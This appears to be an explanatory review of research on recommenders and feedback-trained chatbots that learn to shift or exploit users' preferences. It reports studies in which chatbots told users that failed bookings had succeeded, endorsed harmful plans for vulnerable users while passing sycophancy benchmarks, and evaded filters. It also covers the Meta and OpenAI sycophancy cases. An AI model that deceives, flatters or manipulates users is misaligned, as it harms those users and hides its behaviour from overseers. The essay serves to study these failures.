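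The simulation compared five recommenders. One picks items at random. Two are bandits that learn from clicks. The first uses an upper confidence bound (UCB), as LinUCB does, and the second uses Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible click rate for each item and shows the items with the highest draws. An "Oracle" knows the user's current interests and shows the top five items, and an "Optimal Oracle" shows the five items with the highest rates. The user's interests drifted from their starting point under all five. The drift was slowest under random selection, followed by UCB, Thompson sampling and the Oracle, and was by far the fastest under the Optimal Oracle. Neither the bandits nor the Oracle plan ahead, yet under both the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to the few items shown.

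The Optimal Oracle moves interests fastest by seeking out the items to which people react most strongly, in either direction. Jiang and colleagues describe it as maximising long-term engagement, which would make its speed look like evidence for the manipulation incentive, but their update rule does not support that description. If an item has a rate of 0.01 and the user's interest in it starts at −0.5, the user clicks on it 38% of the time, so each showing lowers the interest by 0.0024 on average and clicks become rarer. About half the items start with negative interest, so two or three of the five that the Optimal Oracle keeps showing will usually end up with almost no clicks. Jiang and colleagues saw interests plunge as well as soar under it. A recommender that planned for clicks would choose fast-rising items that the user already leaned towards.

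*Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021), by researchers at Facebook and Harvard, models a design closer to commercial practice. Its recommender uses matrix factorisation, which describes each user and each item by a short list of numbers and combines the two lists into a score. The system uses this score to predict whether the user will like the item and to set the probability of showing it. After each response, it adjusts the user's numbers to reduce its prediction error, and it is not rewarded for later clicks.

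Kalimeris and colleagues simulated users who like an item more than the system predicts if its score is positive, and less if the score is negative. With the published formula and a moderately impressionable user, an item with a score of 0.5 has a predicted 62% chance of a like and a true chance of 79%. The system corrects its error by raising the score. When the score reaches 1, the prediction is 73% but the true chance is 85%, so the system raises the score again. Under mild conditions on the items, they proved that the process could settle only where the system has no information about the user's tastes, and that any departure from that point grows. In their simulations, items moved towards either a 0% or a 100% chance of a like.

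Accurate learning drives the loop here. The simulated user's taste always stays a little ahead of the system's estimate, so every improvement in the estimate also moves the taste. When Kalimeris and colleagues made the system adjust less readily over time, the amplification slowed. They also gave some users a leaning towards a rare class of problematic items. The recommender grew steadily more likely to show these items with use, even when they made up only 0.1% of the catalogue, because ordinary items of similar character led it to them.

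They then ran an experiment on a real Facebook video service with about 37,000 users in each of two groups. All had been seeing a high proportion of videos with borderline nudity, which averaged over a quarter of what they watched in a week. For one group, the researchers multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1. Over three weeks this group saw fewer of them, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. The experiment did not measure whether anyone's tastes had changed, but it suggests that the system had been showing these users more of the videos than was good even for engagement.

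A longer planning horizon might have corrected that mistake, so myopia may not be the safe option. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give clickbait as the standard example. Clickbait gets a click now but erodes the user's trust in later recommendations, so a system that looks only one step ahead always shows it, while one with a longer horizon learns to avoid it. They conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

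Some apparent drift involves no change in people. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) points out that a system that learns a user's preference for one item will recommend that item more, collect more data about it and then recommend it even more, even if the user's preferences stay the same. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020) measured how far the mix of genres in each simulated user's profile moved from its starting point, and found that the profiles became more alike over repeated rounds of recommendation. A profile records what a person chose from the items on offer, so it can narrow because the system offered a narrower range. In the news simulation, the researchers can avoid this confusion because they have direct access to users' true interests.

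The direction of the drift depends on how the modeller assumes people react to repetition. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) contrasts the self-reinforcing loops of Jiang and Kalimeris with evidence that users quickly get bored of very similar recommendations. If simulated users got bored this way, an accurate recommender would weaken their interests by recommending what they like, and the same path-cutting experiment could give a quite different result.

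### Estimating what users would have wanted

Farquhar and colleagues could calculate the default course of their users' interests because they had the simulation's equations. On a real platform they would have to estimate it, and they point out that experiments alone cannot do this beyond a single time step if a variable lies on both a path the objective keeps and a path it removes. For example, a recommendation that brings a user back more often earns more clicks directly, but it also exposes the user to more posts that change their interests. The objective should count only the first effect. An experimenter can randomise the recommendations but cannot make the extra visits have one effect without the other.

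Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual Control Incentives*, show how an attempt to remove the incentive could fail. They imagine a mobile game that picks opponents for new players so as to sell them weapons. A longsword and a flashy, expensive mace are equally good, but new players who lose to someone with the mace come to overrate it and buy it. To stop this, the designer tells the system to predict purchases as if the player's ranking of the weapons had not changed. But the lost match also taught the player how to fight with a mace. Because the changed ranking and the new skill always occur together in the system's data, it may attribute the purchases to the skill, which the designer did not tell it to hold fixed. It would then keep matching new players against opponents with the mace.

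The news simulation has a similar pair of variables, since good recommendations raise both interest and loyalty. The problem did not arise there because the researchers calculated the modelled interests from known rules. A platform that had to learn the effect of each variable from its logs would be more likely to have this problem. One of the researchers who defined control incentives replied to Armstrong and Gorman that the team had added "instrumental" to the term to distinguish it from control as a side effect.

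Even with a perfect estimate, the system could still cause harm. Carroll and colleagues class the path-specific objective among those that judge outcomes by the preferences a person would have had without the system, and they test it on an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In the example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he does nothing about it, and he would hate being one. Without the system he would go on wanting to be a poet, so a system that optimises his undisturbed preferences pushes him to become one and keeps him at it. The system has no incentive to change what he wants, but he ends up wanting something else and unhappy with his life.

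*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) objects to any rule that stops recommenders from changing preferences, because users often consent to the change. It argues that a system needs to know which changes users would endorse. The path-specific objective allows these changes to happen by accident but gives the system no incentive to cause them, even for a user who wants help acquiring a taste for opera.

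## Recommenders trained on simulated users with changing tastes, 2022

Farquhar and colleagues removed the credit a recommender gets for changing preferences. Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, a group at Berkeley and MIT, left the credit in place and looked for ways to measure and offset its effects. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), they argue that operators should forecast how a recommender will change its users before deploying it, judge whether the changes are acceptable, and perhaps train the system to avoid those that are not. To test the method, the researchers needed to know what users really wanted, so they simulated the users. They also used the simulation to compare a myopic recommender with one that plans ahead.

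### Tastes on a circle

Each user's taste and each item are directions on a circle, from 0° to 360°. The slides for Carroll and colleagues' conference talk label one end of the scale "dry journalism" and the other "sensationalized news". The engagement from an item is the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's taste, so it is 1 for a perfect match, 0 at right angles and −1 for the opposite direction. Total engagement over a ten-step session is therefore at most 10.

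At each step the recommender offers a slate, a mixture of content with a certain share in each of 36 directions. The user has to pick one item and cannot leave. The choice follows a logit rule, in which better matches are more likely but not certain:

P(x) ∝ s(x) × e^(β u·x)

Here s(x) is the item's share of the slate, u·x is its engagement and β is how consistently the user picks what they like. A user with β = 0 picks at random from the slate.

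In this simulation, β depends on the user's taste, with one peak of 1 at 80° and another of 4 at 270°. If a slate contains all kinds of content equally, the formula gives an average engagement of 0.45 per choice for a user at 80° and 0.86 for a user at 270°. If the slate's content follows a bell curve centred on the user's taste, with a standard deviation of 60°, the averages are 0.74 and 0.89. Users at 270° are more predictable and yield more engagement, which is the situation Russell described in *Human Compatible*.

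Users' initial tastes are centered around 130°, with a standard deviation of 20°, so the average user starts 50° from the weaker peak and 140° from the stronger one.

### Moving towards convenient tastes

The rule for how tastes change comes from economics. Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, propose that people adopt worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences, and that they weigh their current worldview against the one they are considering. In the simplest version of the theory, a person picks the next worldview α′ and an action x that is best under it, so as to maximise

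(1 − λ) U(α′, x) + λ U(α, x)

where U is utility and α is the current worldview. Bernheim and colleagues call such a person naive, because they wrongly expect to keep the new worldview for good. They prove that a naive person cannot go round in circles among pure worldviews (those that are not mixtures). Each switch to a different action has to raise the utility the person gets from acting on their own worldview, so the switching eventually stops.

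Carroll and colleagues replaced worldviews with directions on the circle and utility with engagement. Their simulated users also choose their next taste at random, with convenient tastes more likely, so they can sometimes move to a less convenient one. The paper describes λ, set to 0.9, as a measure of flexibility, but in its formula λ is the weight on current tastes, so these users are rather resistant to change.

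Carroll and colleagues also gave the simulated users expectations about the feed. After seeing a slate, the user expects future slates to be more concentrated on whatever was common in it. The simulation cubes each share of the slate and rescales the results to add up to one. An even slate stays even, but a bell curve with a standard deviation of 60° narrows to about 35°. They base this on availability bias, people's tendency to overestimate how common something is if examples come easily to mind.

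For example, a user at 130° might come to expect only items at 270°. If the user's taste stays the same, each item is worth cos 140°, or −0.77. If the user's taste moves to 270°, each item is worth 0.9 × (−0.77) + 0.1 × 1, or −0.59. The second value is higher, so the user is more likely to move.

With an even feed, a large change in taste doesn't benefit users, because they would then pick items that their current taste strongly dislikes. Small shifts towards a part of the circle where choices are more consistent do benefit them, and the nearest peak in consistency from 130° is at 80°. In the simulation, users who received random recommendations tended to drift towards 80°. Both the myopic and the long-horizon recommender moved users the other way, towards 270°.

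### Two recommenders that differ in one number

Carroll and colleagues trained the recommenders with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that limits how much each update can change the policy. Each recommender is a neural network with a memory of the session, unlike the table-based Q-learning recommender in the voter experiment. At every step it chooses one of six slates. Each slate is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 60°, centred on a different part of the circle.

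The myopic and long-horizon recommenders have the same network and training settings, except that the discount factor γ is 0 for the myopic one and 0.99 for the long-horizon one. To speed up training, Carroll and colleagues gave both recommenders estimates of the user's tastes calculated from the simulation's true equations. A real recommender would have to infer these tastes itself.

The table gives the average totals over 1,000 sessions. The first row measures engagement, judged by the tastes users had at the time. The next two rows score the same items by users' initial tastes and by the tastes they would have had if the recommendations had been random. Carroll and colleagues also trained versions of both recommenders with a penalty for shifting users' tastes.

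| Items judged by | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic, penalised | Long-horizon, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current tastes (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Starting tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Tastes under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender produced 31% more engagement than the myopic one. But the items users chose under it had an average value of zero when measured by their starting tastes, about the same as items picked at random from the whole circle. The average value was negative when measured by the tastes users would have had under random recommendations.

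In this simulation, a slate can affect later engagement by changing the user's tastes and expectations or by revealing more about the user. The recommenders already received good estimates of what a slate could reveal, so the extra 1.78 points from planning probably come mostly from changing users. This measures the gain from manipulation more directly than the click totals in the voter experiment, where the trained learner did no better than a crude baseline.

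The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues that gave the clickbait example also explains why planning ahead can make a long move worthwhile. In one example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He hates the first exposure, which gives a reward of −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later exposure gives +100. Over two steps the system gains nothing, but over three or more it gains by converting him. The paper proves a general version for cases with two possible sets of preferences and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the change raises the long-run average reward, it is worthwhile over a long enough horizon. In the circle simulation, moving a user 140° lowers engagement at first, and only the long-horizon recommender is rewarded for the later engagement.

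### The myopic recommender also moved users

The myopic recommender had a similar but much weaker effect on users. Concern about myopic systems was part of the reason for the project. An earlier version of the work, *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), argued that even these systems "can induce systematic undesirable preference shifts".

The size of the shift is surprising. One of the six slates is centred at 120°, close to where most users start. If the recommender had shown that slate at every step, the items would have scored about 5.4 by the users' starting tastes, even if users had picked from it at random. The myopic recommender scored 1.99, so it must have shown other slates for much of the session.

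Carroll and colleagues do not explain step by step how this happened. Tastes change partly at random, so some users may drift towards 270°, where their choices become more consistent and slates aimed at them earn more. A myopic recommender would then show them matching slates, and their expectation of more such slates would keep them there. The limited choice of slates may also contribute, because all six are concentrated on one part of the circle and the recommender cannot offer the even mixture that lets users drift towards 80°.

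These shifts are a side effect of how the myopic recommender gets immediate engagement, like the drift that Jiang and colleagues found. Myopic choices do not maximise engagement over a whole session, since the myopic recommender trained on engagement alone got less of it than the penalised myopic one (5.71 against 6.20).

### A penalty based on other versions of the user

To discourage the shifts, Carroll and colleagues chose two "safe" reference paths for a user's tastes. In one, tastes stay where they started. In the other, which they call natural preference shifts, tastes develop as they would under random recommendations. They write that the second path would ideally show how tastes evolve in someone who could see and freely choose from all the available content. Nobody can collect data on such a person, so they use random recommendations as a substitute.

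The penalty for departing from a safe path is the engagement of the chosen items under the user's current tastes minus their engagement under the safe tastes. If r is current engagement, r₀ the same items judged by starting tastes and r_rnd the same items judged by tastes under random recommendations, the recommender maximises

r − ν₁(r − r₀) − ν₂(r − r_rnd)

which is the same as

(1 − ν₁ − ν₂) r + ν₁ r₀ + ν₂ r_rnd

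Carroll and colleagues used an equal mixture of the three scores, with both weights at one third. The path-specific objective of Farquhar and colleagues would drop the first term, but here it makes up a third of the reward. The system therefore still earns something by shifting users' tastes, but it loses more if the items would not have suited their earlier tastes.

The long-horizon recommender reached a sum of 16.05 with the penalty and 6.33 without it. The penalised systems were trained to maximise this sum, so a high value mainly confirms that training worked. The better evidence is that users' tastes stayed closer to both safe paths with the penalty than without it.

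Engagement fell 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company would probably disagree. The loss is about 8% compared with the myopic recommender, which is closer to what many platforms already use.

The penalty compares items with tastes rather than one set of tastes with another, so it can be negative. Under the penalised long-horizon recommender, the chosen items scored 6.21 by users' starting tastes and 5.28 by their current ones, so users' tastes had changed and the items suited the earlier tastes better. Kasirzadeh and Evans raised the same objection to the frozen-user design.

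The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues describes further problems with both reference paths. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when training begins, a system that serves his starting tastes will keep exposing him to conspiracy theories. If he changes his mind for some other reason, the system will push him back. Regularly updating the starting tastes may not help, because by then Bob would ask for more of the same. Using natural shifts as the reference avoids some of these problems, but it rules out help that would leave people better off than they would have been on their own, which is what a teaching system is supposed to provide.

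### Forecasting tastes from logged choices

A real platform cannot observe users' tastes directly, so the penalty requires an estimate of them. Carroll and colleagues built a forecaster that learns only from records a platform would have: the slates it showed and the items users chose. They used 10,000 simulated sessions of ten steps each and held back a quarter of the sessions for testing.

The forecaster is a small transformer, the type of neural network used in language models. It takes the slates and choices so far and produces a probability for each possible taste the user might have next. Training never provides the correct taste. It combines the forecast with the next slate, using the choice rule, to predict which item the user will pick:

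P(next choice) = Σ_u P(choice | taste u, next slate) × P(taste u | history)

Training then adjusts the network to make the user's actual choice more likely. Different forecasts of taste can lead to the same predicted choices, so accurate predictions of choices do not guarantee that the forecast tastes are right. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this but did not find it to be a problem in their simulation.

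To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers run it against the trained network. The recommender offers a slate, the network samples a choice, and both are added to the history for the next step. Averaging many runs shows how tastes would probably develop. Calculating the penalty also requires an estimate of what the same user would have wanted if recommendations had been random from the beginning. A second network infers the user's starting taste from their later choices, and a third predicts how that taste would have developed from there.

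The method depends on knowing the choice rule, including how β varies around the circle. Carroll and colleagues say the problem seems too difficult without some such assumption. When they gave the forecaster a wrong rule, its predictions got worse, including its predictions of choices, which a platform can check. An operator could therefore compare several rules and keep the one that predicts choices best.

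On the held-back sessions, the forecaster did nearly as well as an exact calculation using the simulation's true equations. It also reproduced the drift under random recommendations quite closely. Carroll and colleagues treat this as a test on a recommender absent from the network's training data, but the test was easy. Half the sessions came from a recommender that showed the even slate 80% of the time. If it chose independently at each step, about 11% of those sessions, or 400 of the 7,500 training sessions, would have contained only even slates, just as sessions under the random recommender do.

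### How well the forecasts ranked recommenders

Judging recommenders that try to shift users is a harder test for the forecaster. Carroll and colleagues trained two pairs of long-horizon recommenders, one pair on the true simulated users and the other on the forecaster's imitation of them. They then scored all four, once with the true equations and once with the forecaster. The sums combine the same three scores as in the earlier table.

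| Long-horizon recommender | True engagement | Forecast engagement | True sum | Forecast sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on true users, no penalty | 7.49 | 5.58 | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Trained on true users, penalised | 5.28 | 5.42 | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Trained on forecaster, no penalty | 6.40 | 6.49 | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Trained on forecaster, penalised | 5.48 | 5.78 | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The forecaster and the true equations both scored the two penalised recommenders well above the two unpenalised ones. The penalised recommender trained only on the forecaster's imitation users scored 15.52 with the true users, almost as high as the 16.05 for the one trained on the true users. This is the most encouraging result for practical use, because a platform could train this way without experimenting on people.

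The two penalised recommenders swap places in the forecasts, so Carroll and colleagues are not quite right that the forecasts keep the recommenders in the same order, although the differences between those two are small. The test is also fairly easy, because the penalised and unpenalised recommenders are so far apart that even a rough estimate would separate them. It leaves out the myopic recommenders, which would have been harder to place.

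More seriously, the forecasts were too favourable to the recommenders that shifted users most. For the unpenalised recommender trained on true users, the forecaster predicted a score of 2.05 under random-recommendation tastes, but the true score was −1.09. The forecaster also missed most of the gain from shifting users: this recommender earned 2.2 more engagement than its penalised counterpart, but the forecast difference was less than 0.2.

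The training data probably explain this. In half the sessions, the recommender picked a new slate at random at each step from 72 possibilities, and in the other half it mostly showed the even slate. Hardly any session would have pushed a user in one direction from start to finish, as a recommender that has learned to shift tastes would do. The forecaster therefore has the least data on the behaviour it is meant to detect. More varied logs would help, but a platform can get them only by exposing some users to that behaviour.

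Broadly similar forecasters have worked on a real service for a simpler task. In *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems*, Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues (2024) simulated new YouTube Music users picking artists they like at sign-up, to test different ways of choosing which artists to show. They trained their models on data from several earlier methods, because a model fitted to one method often fails when another replaces it. They report that the simulation reliably predicted how new methods would perform with real users.

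Hsu and colleagues inferred people's real tastes from the artists they listened to most in the weeks after sign-up, and they note that the service's own recommendations influence that listening. Their success supports the part of the method that predicts choices, but not the part that forecasts how a recommender changes tastes, because they only predicted choices within a single sign-up session.

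### A simulation built so that the incentive would pay

Carroll and colleagues state that they chose the set-up so that a reinforcement learning recommender would act on its incentive, and that real settings may not have this property. The gap between the two peaks in β matters most. It makes users at 270° worth more to the recommender than users at 80°, and nothing outside the simulation determines its size. Moving users all the way to 270° also carries less risk than it might on a real service, because users cannot leave when the recommender offers things they dislike. A feed concentrated on one kind of content makes users expect even more of it, which helps the recommender shift their tastes.

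The experiment therefore shows that a standard deep learning method can learn to manipulate users when manipulation increases its reward, but it provides little evidence about how often that would be the case. Carroll and colleagues do not report a run with the same β everywhere on the circle, which would have shown how much of the movement depends on the reward for predictable users. In the abstract of a March 2023 talk, *User Manipulation in Recommender Systems*, Carroll (2023) still asked whether recommendations are enough to manipulate users and whether real systems will act on the incentive.

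The theory of chosen preferences behind the simulated users is also open to question. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* that the simulation study never discusses whether the theory is relevant to recommender systems. Their paper shares an author with the study. Bernheim and colleagues use the theory to explain things like conformism and sour grapes, in which people come to dislike what they cannot have.

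Curmei and colleagues model other psychological effects that would change what a recommender could do. In their version of mere exposure, a person's taste moves a fixed fraction of the way towards each item shown, however much they like it. A recommender could still lead users round the circle to 270°, one slate at a time. In their version of hedonic adaptation, tastes return to a fixed baseline whatever the recommender shows. If this were the only effect, no recommender could shift users' tastes, and a long-horizon one would have no more reason to try than a myopic one.

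Another approach is to let a language model determine how simulated users' tastes change. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 simulated film fans, each played by a language model, browsed a service that recommended only action and horror films. After more than 20 pages, they tended to rate films in those genres higher and films in very different genres lower. This approach replaces the designer's formula for how tastes change with the language model's predictions of how people respond to repetition. The developers say that the result needs further validation on other data.

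## The same question asked of chatbots trained on user feedback, 2024 to 2026

The recommenders in the earlier simulations chose from short menus, but a language model composes its own replies and isn't limited to options that researchers listed. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), two of whom had worked on the circle simulation, studied the question in chatbots in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with a chatbot that already behaved safely, trained it further on the approval of simulated users, and examined what it then wrote.

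### Four kinds of conversation

The experiment has four environments:

- In therapy-talk, the user describes a problem such as gambling, drinking or anger to a therapy chatbot, which replies once.
- In booking-assistance, the chatbot tries to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event. The booking tool returns an error, which the user cannot see.
- In action-advice, the user is unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as start smoking. The user may then do it and come back to talk about it.
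- In political-questions, the user asks a question that gives away their own views, and the chatbot replies once.

Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations, enough that the chatbot never trained on the same one twice. Another language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In most environments, the simulated user was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that Williams and colleagues also trained as the chatbot. The reward was the average rating, weighted by the probability the simulated user gave each number.

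A sentence in the simulated user's instructions sets what the user wants. For example, one kind of overspending user "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend". Williams and colleagues call such users gameable, meaning that harmful replies can win their approval. Training repeats four steps:

1. The current chatbot holds 160 conversations in an environment.
2. The simulated users rate them.
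3. The ten best-rated conversations become positive examples and the ten worst become negative ones, in place of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons of a real product.
4. An algorithm called Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) makes replies like the positive examples more likely and replies like the negative ones less likely.

Training stopped when the ratings stopped rising.

### Harmful replies after a few rounds

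Before this training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave almost no problematic replies outside action-advice, although it already tended to agree with users about politics. Training with gameable users produced harmful behaviour within a few rounds, and the behaviour grew more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit was considering selling the pharmacy's medication to buy tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice. In booking-assistance, it told users that failed bookings had gone through. In action-advice, it reassured a transplant patient who was considering skipping an anti-rejection drug.

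Three sizes of Google's Gemma-2, up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful. Chatbots that learned only from the best-rated conversations did too, though more slowly and less reliably.

### Two users in a hundred

In those runs every user was gameable, which is unrealistic for therapy-talk because many people who ask for help would rather hear a hard truth than have a bad habit validated. Williams and colleagues therefore added users who reward appropriate advice. The chatbot could tell the groups apart by notes on each user, similar to the memory feature in commercial chatbots. The notes suggested that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the therapist and that the others were independent.

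When only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot still learned to give them harmful advice, while it treated the other 98% much as it had before training. Williams and colleagues illustrate this with a chef who shouts at his staff and his wife and wants to stop. When notes about him described him as independent, the chatbot praised his courage and offered to explore the causes. When they described him as gullible, it answered the same message by calling his staff incompetent and saying his wife should be more submissive.

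This result depends on how well the notes identify people. Suppose a harmful reply raises a gameable user's rating by g and lowers anyone else's by l. If the chatbot thinks the user is gameable with probability p, the harmful reply pays when

p × g > (1 − p) × l

With no information about the user, p is 0.02, so harmful advice scores higher on average only if g is more than 49 times l. On a scale from 1 to 10, g cannot exceed 9, so this could happen only if other users hardly minded the advice. With the experiment's notes, p is close to 1. Real notes would be noisier. If the telltale trait also appeared in the notes of 10% of the other users, only 17% of the people with that trait would be gameable, and g would have to be more than about five times l.

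Williams and colleagues varied the cue in further runs of therapy-talk, with half the users gameable:

| How the two groups differ | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|
| Notes mention a liking for red (gameable) or blue (others) | Targeting, faster than with the "gullible" notes |
| No notes, clearly different messages | Targeting, faster than with the "gullible" notes |
| No notes, subtly different messages | Poor targeting with one reply, good targeting with two |
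| Identical opening messages, two replies | Harm in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with others |

They suggest that the "gullible" notes slowed learning because a safety-trained model is more careful with a user it knows to be gullible. In the last row, the chatbot can identify users only from how they respond to its first reply. It often misidentifies them, and about a fifth of its harmful conversations are with people who would not have approved.

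The colour experiment is the best evidence that the ratings cause the behaviour. A liking for red does not make encouragement to drink more appropriate, so the chatbot can only have learned the connection from the reward. The two groups of users also come close to the comparison that Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent requires, because the same training process produces harmful replies to users who rate them highly and ordinary replies to the rest.

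### What the safeguards did

The first safeguard was to mix standard safety data into every round of training. Even when this data made up 75% of the total, it did little to reduce harm in therapy-talk. It did, however, improve the chatbot's scores on public tests. Williams and colleagues ran two tests of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and one of toxic language. Lower scores are better:

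| Chatbot | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy-talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy-talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy-talk with safety data mixed in | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

A developer who relied on these tests would have rated the last chatbot the safest of the four. The chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as the original, because none of the test questions came with the notes that trigger the harmful replies.

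The second safeguard used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. Four versions of this filter often reduced harm, but none was clearly best. In therapy-talk and political-questions, the filter caught most of the bad conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In booking-assistance, the filter stopped the false claims of success, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. For example, it suggested to someone who wanted a film festival pass that reading subtitles for several films could be tiring. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on the project, Carroll compared this to whack-a-mole, because the incentive remains after each form of the behaviour has gone.

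Reading the chatbot's reasoning did not help much either. When Williams and colleagues asked the therapy chatbot to reason in writing before it replied, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one test, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain a drug would kill the user, but only one of 20 replies advised against taking it.

### A formal model of people who change

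The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues that gave the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories also supplies a general model. A Markov decision process has one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of reward functions R_θ, where θ stands for everything that affects how a person judges an outcome, including preferences, beliefs and moods. The system's action a can change both the state s of the world and θ, according to the probabilities

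T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

Different values of θ may favour different policies, and then the model alone cannot settle which policy is best. The designer has to choose whose judgement counts. Training on feedback as it arrives makes that choice implicitly, because it maximises the sum over time of

R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

in which the person as they are at each moment judges that moment. As Bob's case showed, this objective can reward a system for changing the person. If the designer instead learns a reward function once and keeps it, the initial θ judges everything. A therapy chatbot trained this way may go on encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that a user, Charlie, endorses now but would have come to question. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either permits influence that people would object to or is so cautious that doing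 nothing is often the best policy.

In therapy-talk, the conversation ends after one reply, so the two objectives are the same and the chatbot gains nothing from changing the user's later judgement. The harm comes from giving people what they already approve of, as in Charlie's case. Under the definition used for recommenders, this is not a manipulation incentive, because the chatbot does not need to change anyone's preferences. Williams and colleagues make this distinction, calling the behaviour feedback gaming and keeping "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to a person. Action-advice is closer to the recommender simulations, because a user who takes the harmful step has a good experience and may rate later replies more highly.

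### A replication with eleven models

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, repeated three of the environments, leaving out booking-assistance, with 11 open models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half the users were gameable. A separate judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scored how harmful each reply was, and the main measure was the difference in harmfulness between replies to gameable users and to other users. Three human raters who scored 150 of the replies agreed with the judge almost as well as with one another.

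The effect of model size depended on the environment. In therapy-talk, larger models had smaller gaps, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm. The correlation was +0.81 in action-advice and +0.72 in political-questions. To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed action-advice step by step until it resembled therapy-talk. Telling the model it was a therapist was enough to remove the positive correlation. A negative correlation appeared only when they also stated the user's vulnerability explicitly and removed differences in writing style between the two groups. They conclude that larger models respond better to explicit warnings, but are also better at detecting and exploiting a validation-seeking tone.

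Safety training explains the protection in therapy-talk. Two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training became about as harmful as the smallest chatbots.

Williams and colleagues argued that the ratings could reach their maximum only if the chatbot exploited gameable users. Eshuijs and colleagues found that larger models earned high ratings in therapy-talk with much less harm, partly because replies that included a question for the user scored well. Within each model family, though, the model with the highest reward was also the most harmful.

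The training method may explain some of the disagreement. Eshuijs and colleagues used GRPO, an algorithm that compares five replies to the same message, whereas the KTO set-up picks the best ten of 160 conversations. A harmful reply that the chatbot writes 1% of the time will appear in about 5% of groups of five, but in 80% of batches of 160, where a high rating can get it selected for training. The amount of training also differed, because Eshuijs and colleagues stopped after 600 messages rather than when the ratings levelled off. None of their 11 models is recent, and they leave open whether the pattern holds for the largest ones.

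### Training on the approval of real users

Two companies have reported the results of training a deployed assistant on its users' reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied Meta's AI assistant, where users attach a heart to about one reply in a thousand. They trained a model on a million conversations to predict hearts, then used its predictions as part of the reward for a new version of the chatbot. They kept the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3, and tried weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for hearts.

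They tested the three versions on live users, with at least a million messages per version. The version with no reward for hearts received about 1,000 hearts per million replies. Hearts rose by 9.7%, to about 1,097, at the lower reward weight and by 28%, to about 1,280, at the higher one. The smaller gain is uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from under 1% to 19%, and was calculated as if every message were independent, although one person may send many. Scores from the separate helpfulness model fell by 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one.

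The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, and it learned to say "bye" more often. Users tend to leave a heart when a conversation ends, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The share of replies containing the word rose from 0.72% to 2.0% and 2.8%, and the most heavily trained version sometimes repeated it turn after turn to a user who had not tried to leave. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. That breakdown is not enough to tell whether the chatbot treated vulnerable users differently from others with similar requests.

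The other case is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released to all users on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI also found that stored user memory worsened sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

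Users in OpenAI's A/B tests before the release liked the new version. Some expert testers felt the chatbot's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and released it. The benchmark scores in the Williams experiment had been similarly reassuring. The OpenAI case is weaker evidence about cause, because the update combined several changes and OpenAI did not report separate results for each. Meta's test varied only the weight on hearts, so it shows more clearly that approval training changed what the chatbot wrote.

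### How this differs from the recommender simulations

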